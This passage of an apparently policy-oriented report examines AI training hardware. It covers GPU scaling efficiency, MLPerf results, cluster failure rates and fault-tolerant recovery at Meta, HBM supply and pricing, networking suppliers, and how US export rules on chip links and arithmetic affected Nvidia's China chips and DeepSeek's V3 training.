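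A developer might instead add GPUs to finish the same work sooner. With the batch fixed at 32 passages, increasing the number of GPUs from 16 to 256 cut the share of peak speed they reached from 40% to less than 15%, so sixteen times as many GPUs trained the model less than six times as fast. That batch is tiny by current standards, which exaggerates the effect, but the share of peak speed also fell by more than 30% in larger tests on 512 to 2,048 GPUs.

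The study also compared the H100 with the older A100, using the best way of dividing the model on each:

| | A100 | H100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 990 | 3.2 times |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 1.7 times |
| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 600 | 900 | 1.5 times |
| Scale-out network per server (GB/s) | 200 | 400 | 2.0 times |
| Share of peak speed | 59.7% | 40.8% | |
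| Arithmetic speed achieved (trillion FLOP/s) | 186 | 404 | 2.2 times |

The H100 was only 2.2 times as fast in practice, much closer to the improvement in its memory and links than in its arithmetic. This agrees with the calculations, in which H100 servers also reach their efficiency limit in smaller runs than A100 servers. But the memory, NVLink and scale-out network all changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Fernandez and colleagues left a comparison of different networks between servers for future work, so their tests don't directly measure how much speed a developer would lose if only the links were slower.

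### MLPerf

MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the main public benchmark for training hardware. It measures how fast a system can train a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*.

In the latest round, published in November 2026, Nvidia (2026) entered Vera Rubin for the first time. One of the tests trains DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that four times as many Rubin GPUs trained it almost four times as fast, an efficiency of about 97%. Nvidia had also run the test on a much larger Blackwell cluster in the June round:

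| System | GPUs | Round | Minutes to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 256 | November 2026 | about 16 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1,024 | November 2026 | 4.14 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 1,024 | November 2026 | 8.03 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 8,192 | June 2026 | 2.02 |

On the GB300, eight times as many GPUs trained the model four times as fast, so efficiency fell to about 50%. The comparison is imperfect because the two results come from different rounds and used different software. Efficiency fell less for Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia trained it in 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell GPUs in November 2025 and in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 in June 2026. That is 88% of a proportional speedup, though newer software probably helped.

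Published training times don't separate the part of this loss that comes from the network from the part that comes from larger batches. Larger clusters tend to use larger batches, and beyond the critical batch size each extra token contributes less to training.

Per GPU, Rubin was between 1.4 and 2 times as fast as the GB300 across the seven tests, with the largest speedup on the DeepSeek-V3 test. Rubin was only 1.4 times as fast on the reinforcement learning test, which is surprising because that test includes a lot of decode and Rubin's memory is 2.4 times as fast as Blackwell's. The test is new and this comparison used only 64 GPUs, so the software may not yet make good use of the hardware. Nvidia has rerun three of the other tests on Rubin with newer software and got faster times.

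Vendors tune their software for these tests and choose which ones to enter. Only Nvidia's hardware has results for all seven tests. Google (2026) published ten results, some on its own TPUs and some on Nvidia GPUs. MLCommons publishes vendors' descriptions of their own results, but notes in its *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026) that these do not reflect its views. MLPerf results are best read as the speed a vendor's own engineers can reach on a healthy cluster. The large runs provide almost no evidence about reliability because they last only a few minutes.

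### Why one failure can stop a run

In synchronous training, every GPU waits for the combined gradient before it starts the next step. If an HBM stack has an uncorrectable error or the link to a GPU fails, that GPU's part of the result never arrives and the others keep waiting. They usually can't continue without it, because the communication software fixes the list of participants when the job starts. The operator has to stop the job, replace the faulty server and restart from the last checkpoint. Rerouting can avoid this when a link between two switches fails, since there are normally other paths, but a GPU with one NIC has no other path to the network.

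The risk grows with the number of parts. If each GPU and the equipment around it causes a failure once every M hours on average, a cluster of N GPUs has one every

M / N

hours. Meta trained its 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, according to *MoFa* (2025). That is one every 3.1 hours, so M is about 50,700 hours, or almost six years. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes and a cluster of a million would have one every three minutes.

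Operators' records give quite different values of M. In the next table, the first row uses the 17 failures that Lablup counted in 55 days. The last two rows come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta. The third row assumes eight GPUs per server.

| Cluster | GPUs | Time between failures | M (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
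| Lablup | 504 | 78 hours | 4.5 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 |
| Meta, estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 |

Some of the variation may come from different definitions of a failure, but the two most recent Meta figures are still hard to reconcile. If failures increase in proportion to the number of GPUs, the rate in the 32,000-GPU job implies one every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, whereas the reported figure is one every 18 minutes. Larger clusters may have less reliable networks or newer, less tested machines, but Salpekar and colleagues say only that the 18-minute figure comes from production data.

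### What breaks

The 32,000-GPU job is especially useful because Salpekar and colleagues list its 678 interruptions by cause. These are the largest causes and the others that involve memory or networks:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal connections, including GPUs and storage | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in the communication software | 61 | 9.0% |
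| GPU arithmetic | 50 | 7.4% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Memory built into the GPU (SRAM) | 8 | 1.2% |
| Server RAM | 2 | 0.3% |

Arithmetic faults used to be the largest cause of interruptions, but Meta reduced them, partly by removing misbehaving GPUs quickly, and HBM became the largest cause. A single HBM stack is still very reliable. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Assuming each server had eight H100s with five stacks each, an average stack interrupted training about once in 200 years. But 32,000 GPUs have 160,000 stacks, so HBM interrupted the job about twice a day.

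HBM failures are a further drawback of making up for weak chips with large numbers of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has more than five times as many HBM stacks as the Nvidia rack with similar 16-bit speed. If its stacks were as reliable as Meta's, it would have over five times as many HBM failures for the same amount of arithmetic.

Switches and cables caused only 5% of the interruptions. The network's share could be as high as 14% if it also caused all the timeouts, but a timeout only means that some GPU did not respond in time. Failures within the scale-up network also seem fairly rare. According to ByteDance data that Lablup reproduces, NVLink errors caused 1.7% of the faults in clusters with about 1,500 servers.

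Silent data corruption is harder to deal with because a faulty processor produces a wrong number without reporting an error, and the all-reduce then mixes that number into every copy of the model. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions in the "numerical errors" row to seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six such interruptions in the Llama 3 run and Google's estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini's training.

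### Checkpoints, spares and recovery time

On average, a failure happens halfway between two checkpoints, so the cluster has to repeat half an interval's work as well as restart. With recovery time R, checkpoint interval c and time between failures T, the share of time lost is roughly

(R + c/2) / T

The cluster that Lablup describes saves a checkpoint about every two hours and has a failure every 78 hours, so repeating lost work takes up only about 1.3% of its time. Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost 3 to 5% of its time in total. If failures came every 18 minutes on average, a run that saved every two hours would have about a one in 800 chance of reaching its next checkpoint.

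Besides saving more often, operators have to restart quickly after a failure, which starts with finding the faulty machine. Meta's diagnostic tool collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and works out which GPUs the others are waiting for. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server 98% of the time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a similar system that ByteDance built for clusters with tens of thousands of GPUs.

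Next, getting a replacement machine through Meta's data-centre software could take up to five minutes, though using a spare server that is already running saves most of that time. The GPUs must then reconnect to one another, which took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000, even with Meta's modified communication software. Meta's separate paper *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes that software. Finally, the first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

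Salpekar and colleagues put the total training time lost to each failure at up to 10 minutes for a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes and each takes the full 10 minutes, the cluster trains for only eight minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time. This overstates useful training time because it doesn't account for repeating the work done since the last checkpoint.

### A test on 98,000 GPUs

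Meta divided 98,304 H100s into 12 groups of 8,192 so that when a GPU fails, only its group stops. Each group trains its own copy of a model with several trillion weights. Once the stopped group has new hardware, it loads the current state of the model from the server RAM of a healthy group. It then contributes a gradient of zero to the next all-reduce and receives the same total as the others, so its copy matches theirs again.

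Meta's cluster covered four buildings. A message between buildings took 30 times as long as one within a rack, and the GPUs could use 2.8 times as much bandwidth as the shared links between buildings provided. Meta therefore kept each copy of the model inside one building, so that only the gradients exchanged between copies had to travel between buildings.

Each GPU sustained about 450 trillion FLOP/s, or 45% of the H100's 16-bit peak. This is slightly higher than the 41% that Fernandez and colleagues reached on the H100 when they compared it with the A100. If Meta trained in 8 bits, which the paper doesn't specify, the speed was only 23% of the H100's 8-bit peak. The speed per GPU was the same before the failure, while one group was missing, and after it returned.

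The engineers then disabled one group on purpose. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the new method raises effective training time from 44% to 80%, assuming that a failure stalls the whole cluster for three minutes and leaves it with 11 groups for another seven:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

(The paper prints 11/18 in place of 11/12, but its result is right.)

The measured stall was longer. The cluster stopped for about three minutes when the group failed and lost another 100 seconds when the group rejoined, which reduces the effective time to about 72%. The engineers traced 90 seconds of the stall to a software bug and to a feature that smooths changes in power use. They fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the other delay, but had not repeated the test.

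The benefit also depends heavily on the disputed failure rate. With a failure every 50 minutes, ordinary restarts would already give 80%. Salpekar and colleagues were presenting their own method, which looks more valuable at the higher failure rate.

The large test was too short and expensive to show whether missing groups harm the finished model, so the engineers checked this on 256 GPUs with much smaller models trained on 500 billion tokens. Removing up to three groups at a time made training less smooth but did not noticeably change the final quality. The engineers acknowledge that the result may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

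Other companies have disclosed less. Google reported that its system for training Gemini also continues with fewer chips after a local failure, but gave no further details. Companies have little reason to publish records of large runs that went badly, so the available figures probably make very large clusters look more manageable than they are.

### How the calculations compare

Meta's test is consistent with the prediction that networks can still support larger training runs. For a model with 3 trillion weights, each of the 8,192 GPUs in a group holds about 0.7 GB of gradients. To exchange these around a ring of 12 groups, each GPU must send about 1.3 GB. Meta measured 40 to 46 GB/s per GPU for exchanges of this kind, so one would take about 0.03 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for a whole training step.

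The test was still far too small to check the limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated for H100s. At the measured speed and 80% effective time, Meta's 98,304 GPUs would do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, around a seventieth of that limit.

Meta's records also include one direct measurement of the link between server RAM and HBM. The engineers moved part of the optimizer state into server RAM to save HBM, and fetching one gigabyte took about 60 milliseconds. That is about 17 GB/s, roughly a quarter of the 63 GB/s that Yu and colleagues assumed in their simulated server. Using RAM to make up for scarce HBM may therefore be slower than rated speeds suggest.

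Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave out failures, which are the largest gap between their calculation and practice. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a cluster of the 6.5 million H100s needed to reach their limit would have a failure every 28 seconds. If each group had 8,192 GPUs and took 10 minutes to restore, repairs would keep about 21 of the nearly 800 groups offline at any time, or only 3% of the cluster. But in Meta's design, every failure also stalls all the other groups for at least a minute, so the cluster would hardly train at all. Operators would have to make hardware far more reliable or prevent a failure in one group from delaying the others. Otherwise, failures would limit the size of a training run well before bandwidth did.

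## What production and price data show

The scarcest part limits how many accelerators the industry can make, and since 2025 that part has usually been high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Who makes HBM

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) estimates how the three suppliers divide HBM revenue:

| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
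| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

SK hynix built its lead on HBM3E, and Samsung is using HBM4 to catch up. According to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest supplier in 2027.

The investment bank Bernstein thinks Samsung has already overtaken SK hynix in HBM revenue. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports its estimate that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter of 2026 and SK hynix $7.6 billion. Bernstein based this estimate on export statistics for the Korean provinces where each company makes or packages its HBM. It estimates that revenue grew 33% from the second quarter at Samsung and 11% at SK hynix. These rates imply that the two were nearly level in the second quarter, when Counterpoint had SK hynix about 50%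 ahead. Applying the same rates to Counterpoint's shares would leave SK hynix about 25% larger than Samsung in the third quarter. Whether Samsung has overtaken SK hynix therefore depends on whose second-quarter estimate is right.

The number and location of suppliers matter more to a government than their ranking. Two of the three are South Korean, and the third, Micron, is American but makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A US control on HBM therefore needs either the help of other governments or rules that apply to factories abroad.

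### How Epoch AI estimates supply and use

HBM, logic dies (the silicon of the processor itself) and packaging capacity all have to come together at TSMC. TSMC makes the logic dies and packages them with the memory makers' finished stacks in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). For an accelerator with eight HBM stacks, such as Rubin,

finished accelerators = min(sets of logic dies, HBM stacks ÷ 8, packaging slots)

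Extra logic dies are no use to a company that has run out of HBM.

Manufacturers don't publish the quantities in this formula, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents estimates for the four largest US designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips each company sold by the parts in each chip. It counts HBM and packaging about eight weeks before the sale and logic dies about ten weeks before. It also adds chips made but not yet sold, which is a large adjustment for Nvidia, which held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026.

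Total supply needs a different method for each part. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from advanced wafers by an estimated price per wafer. Its results for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 are 4 to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. For packaging, it uses analysts' reports of TSMC's capacity. For HBM, it uses

global HBM market = one company's HBM revenue / that company's market share

Micron's HBM revenue reached nearly $2 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2025. Counterpoint put Micron's share of the HBM market at 21%, which implies a total market of about $9.5 billion and matches Epoch AI's figure for the third quarter. If Micron's true share was 23%, the market would have been $8.7 billion. Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual totals of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025 because they are close to Micron's public estimates.

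### Memory's share of the cost

Epoch AI then calculates what each part contributes to the four designers' spending on components. The ranges below show how far each share could move if every component's cost were at an extreme of its 90% confidence interval:

| Component | Q1 2024 | Range | Q4 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 42–62% | 63% | 54–73% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 10–20% | 13% | 9–19% |
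| Advanced packaging | 19% | 12–27% | 15% | 9–22% |
| Other parts | 15% | 11–21% | 10% | 7–12% |

The two ranges for memory overlap, so the increase from 52% to 63% is not certain. But the increase would disappear only if the cost estimates were wrong in opposite directions in the two quarters, which seems unlikely because Epoch AI used the same method for both. When it varies only the cost of memory, the ranges, 48–56% and 60–67%, don't overlap. The increase also has a simple explanation, since newer accelerators have more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, about twice as much as the H200.

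Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. These are manufacturing costs, and customers pay far more for the finished product. Nvidia alone had $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in a single quarter of 2026. A chip designer with margins that large can absorb a big rise in HBM prices, as long as it can get the stacks.

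### From packaging to memory

Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC expanded that capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The four designers' share then fell to 80–85%.

HBM became the main constraint during 2025. If memory made up a little over half of component spending in 2024, the four designers bought about $12 billion of HBM that year, or two-thirds of the world market. On that estimate, their purchases rose by $20 billion in 2025 to $32 billion, about 90% of the market. They were making more chips and buying more memory for each one, and US export controls had removed competing Chinese buyers from the HBM market in December 2024.

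Logic was less of a problem because the four designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced capacity. Phones, PCs and other products used the rest, so a designer that needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker instead of waiting for a new factory. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious constraint as Rubin and other new accelerators move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

The scarcest part changed within about a year, so a government that wrote its rules around the early 2025 bottleneck would have targeted packaging just as that shortage was easing.

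### Why server RAM, PCs and phones became more expensive

Memory makers produce HBM and ordinary DRAM in the same factories, on the same kind of wafers. HBM needs more silicon per bit, partly because its vertical wires take up space and a failed stack wastes all its dies. AI CERTs, a training company and not an ideal source, says HBM uses nearly three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5. At that ratio, a maker that switches 30 wafers from DDR5 to HBM loses 30 wafers' worth of DDR5 and gains only about as much HBM capacity as 10 wafers of DDR5 would provide.

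Memory makers have also been slow to expand. A new factory costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to build, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. The market research firm IDC (2026) says the big producers have deliberately favoured profit over volume.

As a result, prices rose sharply. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports Counterpoint's estimate that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier. Shipments, measured in bits, grew only about 4%. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. A server with 2 TB of RAM, like those in the cluster Lablup describes, needs about 1,000 of these chips, so their cost rose from about $8,700 to $48,000.

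Buyers of consumer electronics were hit hardest. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%. Dell had expected to raise PC prices by 15–20% going into 2026, and Apple said in June that it could no longer shield its customers from the increases. Carmakers can't easily switch suppliers because qualifying new parts takes them a long time. The large cloud companies also pay more, but they get priority.

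CSIS mainly blames demand for HBM, which was probably right at the start but fits the latest figures less well. Counterpoint says HBM revenue almost doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while DDR revenue rose by 500%. Combined with Epoch AI's figure for 2025, this suggests that HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell from about 22% to 10%. Counterpoint attributes the shift to AI agents, which need many more general-purpose processors that use ordinary DRAM. AI data centres used to have about four GPUs for each such processor and now have about two. Each processor in a Vera Rubin rack also has roughly three times as much RAM as in the previous generation.

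Prices may have reversed the incentive to make HBM rather than DDR5. Counterpoint expects HBM4 to approach $4 per gigabit, while a DDR5 chip at $48 costs $3 per gigabit. If a wafer yields three times as many bits of DDR5 as of HBM, using it for DDR5 brings in more than twice as much revenue as using it for HBM4. According to 권, TrendForce reported in June that problems with HBM4's data signals had delayed SK hynix's qualification, and that the company was using some of the idle capacity for server and low-power DRAM. So demand for server RAM can now limit the supply of HBM, as well as the other way round.

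### Forecasts of a shortage until 2030

SK hynix said in October 2026 that it expected demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, as Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports. It has signed agreements with 14 large customers, typically for five years. Prices follow the market within a range agreed with each customer, and deposits discourage customers from backing out.

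*需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix told its earnings call that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, with requests for more than twice what it could supply. These claims should be read with caution, because signed agreements cover just over half of capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the company is also counting orders it is still negotiating. Customers who fear a shortage tend to ask several suppliers for the same memory, so total requests can overstate what they will buy. With an 80% operating margin, the company also has an obvious interest in persuading customers to sign now.

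Still, other evidence points to a shortage through at least 2027. Counterpoint doesn't expect most of the major new factories to start production until 2028. TrendForce forecasts that ordinary DRAM prices will rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). TrendForce attributes the slower price growth to price ceilings in long-term agreements, which cover nearly half of purchases, and to PC and phone makers reaching the limit of what they can pay.

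### How Nvidia is adapting

Nvidia has reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix to supply more eight-layer HBM4 for Vera Rubin (Wang, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*, August 2026). This is separate from the change planned for Rubin Ultra. SK hynix didn't name the customer, but said on its earnings call that customers with limited memory might want shorter stacks because they can get more stacks from the same supply and so build more accelerators.

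Twenty-four DRAM dies make two twelve-layer stacks or three eight-layer ones, and a smaller share of the shorter stacks fail. If 97% of layers succeed, as in the earlier yield example, 1,000 dies yield about 58 working twelve-layer stacks or 98 working eight-layer ones. With eight stacks per GPU, using the shorter stacks would supply nearly 70% more GPUs from the same dies. Each GPU would have a third less memory but the same memory bandwidth.

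This is a good tradeoff for training, where memory capacity is rarely the main limit, but a worse one for serving long conversations. An official who estimated the number of GPUs from total HBM supply without knowing the stack height would also get the wrong answer.

The bank Nomura has cut its forecast for Nvidia's 2026 deliveries of Rubin and Rubin Ultra from 2.02 million units to 1.63 million, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). Nomura blames low HBM4 yields, a shortage of packaging at TSMC and the difficulty of cooling such dense systems, but doesn't say how much each contributed. SK hynix disputes the claim about yields, at least for its own products, and says its HBM4 yield is above target.

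Nomura treats the problem as a delay. It lowered its 2026 forecast for NVL72 racks from 62,000 to 60,000 but raised its 2027 forecast from 66,000 to 75,000, so the two-year total rose. The 2026 racks can't all be Vera Rubin, because 60,000 of them would hold 4.3 million GPUs, far more than the 1.63 million Rubin units. The 2026 forecast presumably includes Blackwell racks, which would explain why it fell so much less than the Rubin forecast.

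### Warnings of a glut

The memory industry has a long history of booms and busts. Makers order factories when prices are high, the factories open at about the same time several years later, and prices collapse. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) warns that overcapacity is a risk this time too.

Forecasters have changed their outlook more than once. In February 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) described HBM supply and demand as converging, because delays to new accelerators had left customers with unused stock. In June, Counterpoint warned that memory prices could fall sharply in the second half of 2027, as Bloomingbit reported. By November, Counterpoint expected prices to stay strong in 2027.

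Investors are less confident than the memory makers. In late October, SK hynix's shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak, even after rising 11% on the day of its results. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) attributes the fall to fears that AI spending will slow. The Bank of Korea estimated that spending cuts by the big US technology companies could leave South Korea's exports up to $100 billion below earlier forecasts.

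SK hynix is preparing for a possible glut. 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* that the company will build the shells of its new factories early, but open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. That should make a glut less severe if its competitors do the same. It seems fairly safe to assume that memory will stay scarce through 2027. After that, scarcity depends mostly on how much the cloud companies spend on AI, and a forecast for 2030 is of little use.

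### Switches, NICs and optical transceivers

Epoch AI's component data exclude networking and optics. Sales figures for network equipment are also harder to interpret, because ordinary data centres buy many of the same products. The main suppliers are fairly clear:

| Part | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|
| NVLink switches | Nvidia |
| InfiniBand switches and NICs | Nvidia |
| Ethernet switch chips | Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell |
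| Ethernet NICs for AI servers | Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD |
| Optical transceivers | Innolight and Eoptolink (China), Coherent (US) |
| Signal-processing chips in transceivers | Broadcom, Marvell |

American companies design most of the chips in this table, and TSMC manufactures many of them. This gives the US government some leverage over anyone who wants the fastest standard equipment. The government has less leverage over Huawei, which designs its own network equipment and already connects 384 accelerators without Nvidia's switches.

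China also has leverage through transceivers. Innolight and Eoptolink are among the largest suppliers to US cloud companies and to Nvidia, so a Chinese export ban could delay American clusters, though both companies have factories in Thailand that might soften the effect. The US could retaliate by withholding the American signal-processing chips that many of their fastest products contain. Co-packaged optics would gradually weaken China's position because it replaces plug-in transceivers at the switch.

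### Scarcity and control

A shortage limits how many accelerators can be built, and bidding determines who gets them. Frontier developers and their cloud providers can usually pay the most. A cluster of 100,000 Rubin GPUs, about as many GPUs as Meta used in its test, would take only 6% of the 1.63 million units that Nomura expects in 2026. Even a severe shortage could leave enough for several such clusters while universities and smaller companies went without. CSIS expects this kind of gap in access to widen.

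A part can also remain scarce while its supply grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped each year has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold annually. HBM was still scarce in 2025 because demand grew even faster.

Ordinary DRAM is the clearest case of a part that is scarce but hard to control. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron had about 87% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the Chinese maker CXMT had most of the rest. But DRAM goes into nearly every electronic product, so a government that wanted to keep it from AI developers would have to track modules through millions of ordinary sales, and any mistake would affect makers of cars and medical devices. Political pressure in the US is for more supply. Nine industry associations have asked the government to help expand production and direct more memory to consumer companies, though the memory makers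 oppose intervention.

HBM is much easier to single out, because nearly all of it goes into AI accelerators and only three companies supply it at scale. A rule could apply at their factories, before the stacks are built into finished chips. Such a rule costs suppliers less when HBM is scarce, since they can sell any stacks they withhold from one customer to another. Scarcity can also prompt restrictions directly, as with the US condition that certain chip exports to China must not cause a shortage at home. In a glut, suppliers would lose sales by complying and would have more reason to lobby against the rule or look for ways around it.

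## What happened when export rules limited links and memory speed

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted which finished accelerators companies can sell to China. It has changed the technical limits several times, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just inside them. These changes amount to messy natural experiments on whether slower links or slower memory hold back AI developers.

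The rules rate arithmetic by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits the speed doubles and the length halves, which gives the same result. These are the chips that matter here, with Nvidia's ratings:

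| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | TPP | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink, both directions (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 (for China) | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 990 | 15,840 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 (for China) | 990 | 15,840 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 (for China) | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 990 | 15,840 | 4.8 | 900 |

### The link limit of October 2022

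The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued the first limits in October 2022. The bureau explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced chips to design weapons, plan military operations and monitor its citizens. Companies needed a licence to export the restricted chips to China, and officials would normally refuse it.

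The rule restricted a chip only if it passed two thresholds: an arithmetic score of 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP, and a total of 600 GB/s over all its connections to other chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), connections to volatile memory did not count towards that total, so the rule did not limit the speed of HBM.

The rule therefore allowed a chip with slow enough links to have any amount of arithmetic performance. Nvidia cut NVLink to 400 GB/s on both the A800 and the H800 without changing their arithmetic performance or memory. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the original speed as 600 GB/s for both, but that figure is correct only for the A100. The H100 had 900 GB/s, so the H800 lost more than half its link speed. The H800's arithmetic score was still more than three times the rule's threshold.

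The limit also applied to the accelerator, not to the network around it. When asked about routers and switches, the bureau said it had not intended to cover telecommunications equipment. A Chinese company could still give each H800 server eight 400 Gb/s NICs, the same number and speed as in Nvidia's own H100 server.

### Why the link limit disappeared

A year later, the bureau replaced these thresholds. According to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*, the new rule removed the test of link speed. In the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), the bureau tells one commenter that it is keeping the test, but the new thresholds don't contain it.

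The bureau gave no separate reason for dropping the test, but it said it had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. The H800 fits that description, and the Congressional Research Service also presents the change as a response to the chips Nvidia had designed for China. Chipmakers could avoid the rule by limiting link speed, so removing the link test was the simplest way to restrict those chips.

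Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more, however fast its links were. The bureau also added a test for performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. For example, a quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,960, below the main threshold, but the rule would still cover it because its density would be about 19, the same as the whole chip's.

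A lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could sell these to China if they notified the bureau and it did not object within 25 days.

Gaming chips can have a lot of computing power but usually lack fast links, so the old rule mostly did not cover them. When the bureau dropped the link test, it had to write an exemption for chips that companies neither designed nor marketed for data centres. These chips were exempt only if their TPP was below 4,800.

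### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

The best evidence on slower links comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, 37 billion of which are used for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training took 2.788 million GPU hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, this cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

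V3's experts are spread across 64 GPUs in eight servers, and in nearly every layer each token's data has to go to its chosen experts and back. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation. If the GPUs had done one after the other, they would have spent about half their time waiting for data.

DeepSeek's engineers changed both the software and the model to avoid this. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) explains that they avoided tensor parallelism during training because NVLink was too slow for it, and divided the model by layers and by experts instead.

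DeepSeek also restricted the choice of experts. Each token goes to eight of the 256 specialised experts in a layer. These could be on eight different servers, but DeepSeek's software allows at most four. A token crosses the scale-out network once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to any other GPU there that needs it, so the limit halves the worst-case traffic between servers. Sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones halves the outgoing traffic again, though the results come back at 16 bits.

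A new schedule called DualPipe hides most of the remaining delay. It feeds small portions of the batch into both ends of the pipeline, so a GPU can calculate with one portion while it exchanges data for another. This requires keeping a second copy of the weights in memory. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units to manage communication, leaving 15% fewer for the model's arithmetic.

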